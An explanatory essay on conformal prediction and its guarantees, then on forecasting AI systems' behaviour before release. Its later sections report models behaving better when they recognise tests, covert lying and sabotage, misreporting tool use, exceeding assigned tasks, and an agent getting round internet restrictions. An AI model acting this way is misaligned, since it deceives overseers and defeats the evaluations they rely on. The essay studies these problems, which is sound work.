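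Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction in the early 2000s, and it has recently become popular. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, counted 16 computer science preprints that used the term in 2018 and 224 in 2023.

### The procedure

The most common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a finished model and *n* calibration cases that played no part in building it. It has four steps:

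1. Choose a score *s*(*x*, *y*) that measures how badly an answer *y* fits the model's prediction for input *x*. If the model predicts a number *f*(*x*), the usual score is the size of the error, |*y* − *f*(*x*)|.
2. Calculate the score of the true answer for each calibration case.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where α is the share of misses the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
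4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is no larger than *q*.

Suppose a doctor wants to tell patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. A model makes the predictions, and the doctor has 19 calibration patients and sets α to 0.1. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. These are the 19 errors, invented for this example, in millimetres of mercury:

0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6, 5.0, 5.5, 6.1, 6.8, 7.4, **8.0**, 11.2

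The 18th smallest is 8.0. If the model predicts a fall of 12 for the next patient, the doctor gives a range of 4 to 20.

The same steps work when the answer is a category. If a model gives each possible diagnosis a probability, the score can be 1 minus the probability it gave the correct diagnosis. If *q* is 0.85, the output is every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A clear X-ray might get one diagnosis, and an ambiguous X-ray might get four.

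### Why it works

Add the new patient's score to the other 19. Under exchangeability, every order of the 20 patients is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest or any other position up to the largest. (This ignores ties, which can only raise the coverage.) The range contains the true answer exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks 18th or lower among the 20. The probability of this is

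$$P(\text{covered}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{18}{20} = 0.9$$

For other values of *n* and α, rounding *k* up keeps *k*/(*n* + 1) at or above 1 − α. Rounding adds less than 1 to *k*, so without ties the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

The proof does not depend on how the model works or how its errors are distributed. It would fail if the model had been fitted to the calibration patients, because of overfitting.

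A bad model makes the ranges wide, but they still contain the truth at the stated rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. The output is then a random set of labels, large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. So 90% coverage is no evidence that a model is good, and a user also has to look at the size of the ranges.

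If the calibration set is too small, the method has to output every possible answer. With α = 0.1, this happens when there are fewer than nine cases, because the position *k* is then larger than *n*. For a 99% guarantee, it happens when there are fewer than 99.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 cases, about one calibration set in twelve would give true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly that number.

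### Who gets the misses?

The guarantee is an average over all patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. This would happen if 50 of every 1,000 patients were under 25 and the ranges were right for all of the other 950. Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage and the figure for patients with particular characteristics conditional coverage.

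This is a practical problem when a condition is rare. In the first Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, 6.6% of hospital stays involved sepsis. A predictor that always output only "no sepsis" would have been right for 93% of those stays, so it would have met a 90% guarantee without ever warning anyone.

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, or for each true answer. A hospital could use only past sepsis patients to set the threshold for including "sepsis" in the output, which would guarantee that the output includes it for 90% of future sepsis patients. But each group then needs enough calibration cases of its own, at least 19 for a 95% guarantee. The groups also have to be chosen in advance, and a patient belongs to many at once, as Meehl's parolees did.

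The choice of score also affects which cases the sets miss. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score for categories, 1 minus the model's probability for the correct category, gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. An alternative score adds up the model's probabilities from the most probable category down to the correct one. For numerical predictions, dividing the error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty similarly gives wider ranges to patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. These scores often spread the misses more evenly, but they don't guarantee it.

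### No guarantee for every individual

A patient would like a stronger promise, that the range is 95% reliable for people exactly like them:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here *C*(*X*) is the range for a patient with characteristics *X*. Vovk proved in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible source of data. When the characteristics vary continuously, as weight and body temperature do, any method with this guarantee must give ranges whose average length is infinite for almost every patient.

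No calibration patient has exactly the same measurements as the new one, so without further assumptions the calibration data can't rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at those measurements. Only a range that includes every possible outcome is then safe. Doctors assume that similar patients respond similarly, which is usually sensible, but the calibration data can't prove this assumption about how bodies work.

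Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, so that at most 0.5% of patients get a wrong range. Even if all of those patients belong to one group that makes up 10% of the total, only 5% of that group get a wrong range. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this without assumptions.

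How much wider the ranges become depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are about 43% wider than 95% ranges. Protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of patients would require 99.95% coverage, which means ranges about 78% wider and at least 1,999 calibration patients. The ranges would widen even more if extreme errors were more common than in a bell curve.

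A doctor can do better by limiting the promise to certain groups, such as patients with similar measurements. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility proofs for estimating the average or median outcome at each input, so the problem is not limited to ranges.

### When the errors change

All of this assumes exchangeability, which fails if the new cases come from a changed source. Suppose that a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that someone has calibrated its ranges to 90% using a very large number of cases. The ranges extend 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the prediction. If the spread of the errors then doubles, the same ranges extend only 0.82 of the new standard deviation, and their coverage is

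$$2\,\Phi(0.82) - 1 \approx 0.59$$

where Φ is the area under the bell curve up to that point. Other changes have different effects:

| Change after calibration | Coverage of the "90%" ranges |
|---|---:|
| None | 90% |
| Spread of the errors doubles | 59% |
| Spread of the errors halves | 99.9% |
| Predictions become too high by one standard deviation | 74% |

As with any held-out test, more cases from the old source would not help.

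Experiments with images show similar losses of coverage. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, calibrated an image classifier to 90% coverage on ordinary photographs, then tested it on photographs distorted by effects such as fog or noise. Coverage fell to about 79% for the mildest distortions and about 30% for the most severe. The average number of labels in a set rose only from 2.7 to 3.3, so a user looking only at the sets would have had almost no warning that most of them were wrong.

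### Weighting by likelihood ratio

Statisticians have proposed several repairs, each with its own assumptions. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues dealt with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. They give each calibration case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

which compares how common its input is among the new cases with how common it was in calibration. The threshold *q* becomes the score at which the cases with that score or a lower one hold 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is unknown and which therefore counts as infinitely large.

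In the blood pressure example, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 for younger patients and 8 for older ones. At the first hospital 80% of patients are younger, and a threshold of 8 gives 90% coverage. At a second clinic only half are younger, and the same threshold gives 82% coverage. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a younger calibration patient and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for an older one, so each older patient counts four times as much as a younger one. Weighting raises the threshold to about 10.5 and restores 90% coverage. That 90% is still an average over the two groups, with coverage of about 99% for younger patients and 81% for older ones.

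The user has to know the likelihood ratio or estimate it well, which is easy for two age groups but very hard for photographs. If the new clinic treats children and the first hospital treated none, there are no suitable cases to weight. The method also does not correct for a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Reweighting data from earlier weeks could not have corrected Google's flu estimates if the same searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu.

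### A limit on the loss

People often suspect that something has changed without knowing what. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage can then be lost. The user gives each calibration case a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and

$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

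*Z* is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and calibration case *i* swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ between their distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the distribution, so every distance is 0 and no coverage is lost.

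The paper also proves a version that compares only the errors, so it ignores changes that don't affect them. When the spread of independent errors doubles, each distance is at most about 0.54, which limits the fall in coverage to about 54 percentage points. Coverage actually falls by 31 points, from 90% to 59%, so the limit is correct in this example but not very tight.

The formula is more useful as a guide to choosing weights. Suppose that a user has 1,000 calibration cases from before the spread doubled and 100 from afterwards. Every recent case has a weight of 1:

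| Weight of each older case | Largest possible loss | Actual coverage, approximately |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 49 points | 63% |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 89% |

But the threshold now depends almost entirely on 100 cases, so it varies more by chance. If the weights add up to less than 9, a 90% range has to include every possible answer. Setting all the weights to zero guarantees that no coverage is lost, but only because the range then includes every answer, which makes it uninformative.

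Fixed weights keep the full guarantee if nothing has changed, unlike weights based on a mistaken likelihood ratio. When Barber and colleagues tried weights on data about Australian electricity use, coverage stayed close to 90% over a long stretch in which the ordinary method fell far below it. But the user must choose the weights in advance, and can't calculate the limit without knowing how much the source has changed. Giving more weight to recent cases is sensible if change is gradual, but it doesn't protect against a sudden change that begins with the next case.

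### Adjusting after each miss

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 for predictions that arrive in sequence. It needs no assumption about how the source changes. After each prediction, it compares the range with the true outcome and updates the error rate it uses for the next one:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last range missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next range slightly. Nine successes therefore cancel out one miss.

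This is also why the method works. If more than one in ten ranges missed for long enough, $\alpha_t$ would fall below zero, and the method would output every possible answer, which can't miss, until $\alpha_t$ rose again. If misses were too rare, $\alpha_t$ would keep rising and the ranges would shrink until more of them missed. Over a long enough sequence, the share of misses must approach 10%.

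Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, call this a weaker guarantee because coverage holds only on average over the sequence. If the spread of the errors suddenly doubled, the method would need roughly 90 predictions to bring coverage from 59% back to 80%. About 27 of those 90 ranges would miss the true value, instead of the 9 expected at 90% coverage. In principle, a forecaster could meet a long-run target of 90% by giving a range that includes every possible value nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth.

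The method also requires the true outcomes soon after the predictions. It would suit weekly flu estimates, but a court predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years has to make many more predictions before it finds out about its first miss.

### Using cases without answers

Correia and Louizos developed a method for users who have new cases but not their true labels. A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest of these. Finding this range for many new cases gives limits on how far their true scores could differ from the calibration scores, and therefore on how much coverage could be lost. The limit on lost coverage applies to the average loss over all possible values of α, not to the loss at a particular level such as 90%.

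The researchers then let a computer choose calibration weights that make this limit as small as possible. In their experiments, a variant that used rougher but narrower limits gave better coverage than estimated likelihood ratios did. The figures in brackets are the average numbers of labels per set:

| Method | Wildlife camera photographs | Mildest distortions | Most severe distortions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
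| No correction | 80% (24) | 79% (3) | 30% (3) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 80% (26) | 84% (5) | 48% (29) |
| Weights from unlabelled images | 88% (46) | 95% (29) | 84% (266) |
| Ideal calibration for the new images | 90% (52) | 90% (11) | 90% (339) |

For the most severe distortions, even with ideal calibration, prediction sets needed an average of 339 of the 1,000 labels to reach 90% coverage. Sets that large correctly reflect the classifier's uncertainty, but they are useless for identifying what is in the photograph, because calibration can correct the stated accuracy without restoring the accuracy the classifier has lost.

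The learned weights also don't guarantee 90% coverage. They fell short in two of the three columns and overshot in the third, where the sets contained nearly three times as many labels as necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that their method can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and advise users to check for one first.

### Systems that choose their own data

Exchangeability fails in a different way when an AI system selects the next case. In protein design, for example, a model may select the next protein to test based on promising earlier results, so the order of the cases matters.

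Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in theory work even here. Take all the cases, including the new one, without their order. The weight of case *i* is the probability that it came last:

$$P(\text{case } i \text{ is last}) = \frac{\text{total probability of the orders that end with case } i}{\text{total probability of all orders}}$$

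Under exchangeability, every order is equally probable, so each case has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1), as in the ordinary method. Otherwise, the user must know how probable each order is, and 19 calibration cases and one new case have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Prinster and colleagues call the general method "exceedingly impractical to compute".

They derived practical versions for cases where the user knows how the system makes its choices and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. In simulated protein design and other tasks, these versions kept their coverage when existing methods did not. The theorem applies to any source of data, but using it requires being able to describe how that source produces its cases. This supports Cox's point about prediction under new conditions.

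### Filtering a language model's claims

A language model can answer a question in so many ways that a list of all plausible answers would be useless. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead used conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims from an answer.

Their method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, for example based on how often the model repeats the claim when asked the same question several times. People check the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions. Each answer's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or zero if it has no false claims. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is again the 18th smallest score.

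Suppose that the threshold is 0.7. When the model answers a new question, the filter keeps only claims with a confidence above 0.7:

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? | Kept? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.60 | No | No |
| D | 0.50 | Yes | No |

The filter removed the false claim but also a true one. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that no false claim remains is at least 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80–90% on biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, while keeping most of the original text.

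An empty answer contains no false claims, so a filter that deletes everything satisfies the guarantee. Users therefore need to know how much text the filter keeps, just as they need to know how large prediction sets are. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so answers about obscure people could be wrong much more often than answers about famous ones. If people miss an error while checking the calibration answers, the filter may let similar errors through.

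Campos and colleagues consider exchangeability unrealistic for many uses of language models. Each word depends on the words before it, so the words in a text are not exchangeable. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter avoids this difficulty by treating a whole question and its answer as one case. Assuming that these cases are exchangeable is reasonable if the calibration questions are a random sample of what people will ask, but doubtful when researchers wrote the questions or took them from a standard test. Real users ask about new events and follow up on earlier answers. The company may also replace the model, which would require a new calibration. An AI system that recognises the calibration questions as a test may also answer them differently from real ones.

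A company could regularly draw questions at random from recent use and pay people to check the answers. The threshold would then reflect what users had been asking lately, though the guarantee would still not cover a sudden change in their questions. Checking answers is expensive, particularly in fields such as medicine, where each answer needs an expert. With only a few dozen checked answers per field, the coverage in each could differ from the target by several percentage points by chance.

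## Predicting how an AI system will behave after release

Before releasing a language model, its developer wants to know how often it will make false claims, give dangerous instructions, deceive users or act without permission. Nobody can yet work this out from the network's billions of weights. Developers can't switch to a readable model either, because complicated networks are far better at language. Rudin exempted language tasks from her argument for this reason. So developers test the model and extrapolate from the results to how it will behave in use.

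### Success on individual questions

The easiest behaviour to forecast is whether a model will answer a question correctly, because researchers have many examples of both success and failure. But benchmarks usually report only an average, so a score of 80% on a mathematics test does not show which fifth of the problems the model got wrong.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a language model's success on each question from what the question demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating a question from 0 to 5 or more on one ability, field of knowledge or other source of difficulty, such as length. A puzzle about a character's false belief might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and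 the team added a rating for how hard each answer is to guess. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and trained a random forest for each model to predict its successes from the 19 ratings.

The forecasts had an average AUC (0.5 would be guessing) of 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A rival forecaster, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks, but its AUC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and it did much worse on new benchmarks.

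The ratings probably held up better because they describe what makes a question hard, whereas a network that reads the text can also pick up accidental features of a benchmark, as the X-ray networks did with side markers. The ratings also provide a reason for each forecast. If a model can usually handle logical reasoning only up to level 2 and a question requires level 4, people can see why the model will probably fail. But the ratings don't explain how the model reasons.

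These forecasts are good enough for decisions in which a mistake does little harm, such as choosing which model should answer a question or when to pass it to a person. They are less useful for judging safety. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, few of the tasks required a system to act over many steps, and on new benchmarks the AUC fell most for models trained to reason at length. A forecast of what a model can do also doesn't show whether it will do something harmful that is within its ability.

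### From a small test to millions of uses

Harmful behaviour is harder to forecast because it is usually rare. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}$$

A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 uses on average has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, so 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate near that with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. It would take about 300 million clean tests to show, with the same confidence, that 100 million uses would produce no more than one failure on average. The calculation also assumes that the tests and the uses are exchangeable.

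A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone repeats it a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from each test by estimating the probability that a request would produce the harmful output, even if the output never appeared. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more requests.

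If *p* is the probability for one request, they transform it into the score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The highest score to expect among *n* requests rises roughly along a straight line:

$$\psi_n \approx c + d\,\ln n$$

The researchers estimate *c* and *d* from the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line. In effect, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third, and the last two rows are forecasts:

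| Number of requests | −ln *p* | Highest probability of a harmful output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, predicts a straight line like this under fairly general conditions. But the theory is about samples rather than networks, so the line is still a phenomenological law, meaning that it describes the pattern without explaining how the network produces it.

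To test the method, the team generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small part of each set to forecast the highest probability in a much larger part. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more.

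Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which was often tiny. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. For safety, underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it, and the method underestimated it in only 34% of the main forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

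A model can also be dangerous even if each request is very unlikely to produce a harmful output. If 100 million independent requests each have a 1 in 100 million chance of producing one, the probability of at least one harmful output is about 63%.

These experiments tested only the effect of scale. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew their requests from the same source. Real attackers read the model's refusals and change their next attempt, so their requests may become more dangerous in ways that a fixed sample does not reflect.

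### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has millions of users can test a new model on real requests from those users. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) later compared forecasts made this way with what happened after release. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use.

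The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also compared the replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual tests in 7.

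A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. It is harder to do better than assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays had mixed results against that assumption:

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Replay forecast closer than "no change" |
|---|---:|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
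| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 20 |

On the team's main measure, the replays were no better overall than assuming no change. It was similarly hard to improve on old CDC figures with Google Flu Trends. Developers can't use the replays only for the rates that are about to change, because they don't know in advance which ones will. But the replays can often give them warning of a sharp rise, which they could never get by assuming no change.

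The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the error remained even with these users' requests, so that part came from differences between the replay software and the real product. If the software had copied the product perfectly, the forecast for any kind of misbehaviour would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

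The team fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, so the test was blind. It was not strictly a forecast made before release, because the team fixed the forecasts after updating the software, when the model was already in use. The sample also left out business customers, file attachments and people who had not let OpenAI use their data.

Replaying is harder when a model can act. A coding agent may edit files or send messages, and an unreleased model could do damage if it had access to live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the agent's tools, using a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A third model then tried to tell the imitations from real sessions, and chose the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, though a better judge might still find differences.

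Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's data, but they can replay public conversations. Forecasts from WildChat, a collection from 2023–24, were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims.

Replaying conversations is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

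### Tests that a model recognises

An AI system could recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would in use. Its behaviour might therefore depend on whether the result will go into a calibration set, unlike a patient's blood pressure.

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognises that it is being tested. They asked the model whether a conversation was a test, looked in its written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how people will monitor or score it.

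| Source of conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Replays of ordinary conversations seem to avoid most of the clues that let a model recognise traditional tests. But few ordinary conversations give a model a chance to scheme, which means covertly pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging something or escaping supervision. Researchers still have to invent such situations to see what the model does in them, and these are the tests it recognises most easily.

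Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 746 records of tests and real use to 12 models and asked them which records were tests. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three companies' families the newest model scored highest. Recognition was less reliable than in OpenAI's study, perhaps because so many of OpenAI's tests looked like exams. They also found that how realistic a conversation looked depended on which model had written it, which can distort comparisons. Their method measures what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice by themselves or whether they act on it.

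If models behave differently when they recognise a test, even a large set of tests can provide very little information. Suppose a model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Finding no failures in those 100 is still consistent with a failure rate near 3 in 100, or 3 million failures in 100 million uses. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce this uncertainty very slowly, and the developer would not know which tests the model had failed to recognise.

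Training can make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that a new training method had reduced the rate of covert actions such as lying and sabotage from 13% to 0.4% in tests of OpenAI's o3. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that the training also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The two organisations also saw evaluation awareness rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

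Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more often as training progressed, with the rate rising from 20% to 80%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was about 9% in one alignment evaluation, but the tests were different, so the lower figure does not show that the problem is receding. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple formula applied to a network's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with AUCs above 0.7.

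Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 reportedly found no misaligned behaviour at first, but found it at a rate of about 8% when researchers suppressed an internal pattern linked to test recognition. This suggests that the model scored better because it recognised the tests. However, altering a network's internal activity can have other effects, so the model may not misbehave 8% of the time in use.

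*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites evidence that awareness of being tested may have little effect. In one study, only 5 of 25 models behaved differently by more than 1% depending on whether they appeared to be under observation. Another found that mentioning a test had little effect on what a model did next. So awareness alone doesn't prove that a test result is wrong. But a developer can't rely on the average of 25 models, because its own model could be one that behaves differently when observed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, recommends that anyone who bases a safety claim on a benchmark specify which kind of awareness they measured.

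Even if a model does not distinguish tests from real use, its behaviour can change when its work changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model designed to work on difficult problems for a long time. When staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, because the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

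### The evidence behind a release decision

Developers and government institutes increasingly discuss this evidence in terms of safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that they can help show decision-makers whether an advanced AI system is safe.

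A test result is only one part of such an argument. To infer from 10,000 tests without sabotage that a model will not sabotage anything in use, a developer also has to argue that the tests resemble real use, that the model did not behave well merely because it recognised them as tests, and that monitoring would catch what the tests missed. For this reason, Li and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, want developers to report evaluation awareness next to each safety result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

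OpenAI has also treated a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. In August 2026, it postponed its largest planned training run while it used smaller experiments to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* the following month that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

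A month later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Outsiders therefore can't judge from OpenAI's explanation how large the difference was.

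OpenAI made the decision days after disclosing that an agent in training had got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* states that the agent was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

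OpenAI could hold the model back without knowing exactly how often it would deceive users. If a serious failure would do 100 times as much harm as a delay, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. A worrying test result that raises the estimate to 5% therefore justifies waiting, even though the release would probably have gone well. Release is justified only if the evidence brings the chance below 1%, and a clean result on tests that the model may have recognised can hardly do that.

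A bad result can be misleading too. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. Taking such a result at face value would delay the release and lead to some further testing, but that mistake is usually easier to put right than a harmful release.

A bad test result does not always stop a release. Mint reports that the UK institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. A developer can therefore argue that its safeguards make the released system safer than the version tested, but it also needs evidence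 that the safeguards work.

### Can observed behaviour be enough?

Some researchers think behavioural forecasts, together with monitoring, can support many release decisions. Williams and colleagues want developers to publish their expected misbehaviour rates before release and compare them with the real rates afterwards. Over several releases, anyone could see how far off the forecasts usually are. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful output during use, so a developer can act before the output appears. Neither proposal needs an explanation of how the network works. Alex John London's point about medicine applies here too, since waiting for an explanation could mean rejecting systems that careful testing has shown to be useful.

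This argument is convincing for misbehaviour that is fairly common, easy to notice and possible to undo. If a new model lies about using its browser 35 times in 100,000 replies, the developer will soon have thousands of examples and can correct or withdraw the model. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 20 would therefore be embarrassing but not disastrous.

The case for trusting prediction without explanation is much weaker for a claim such as "this model will not sabotage its developer's safety research if it gets the chance". The developer may have no real cases from which to estimate a rate, and even one failure might be unacceptable. Monitoring could come too late, or the model could avoid it. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims and one that does so because it recognises tests can produce the same results, however many recognised tests are run.

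People who want high-stakes claims backed by some explanation of mechanism therefore ask why the model behaved well. The explanation doesn't have to cover the whole network. Knowing what a side marker was for was enough to justify distrusting the X-ray networks, and the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 examined a single internal pattern. The result of that experiment changed how much anyone should trust a perfect score, which more tests of the same kind would not have done.

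The available accounts are not very reliable either. Finding a pattern that corresponds to test recognition doesn't prove that the network uses it, as Vafa's team warned about quantities found inside their orbit network. Researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether behaviour changes, but if nothing changes, they may have suppressed the wrong one. A probe with an AUC of 0.7 ranks an ordinary prompt above a test prompt 30% of the time, so researchers can't use it to rule out that a model recognised a particular test.

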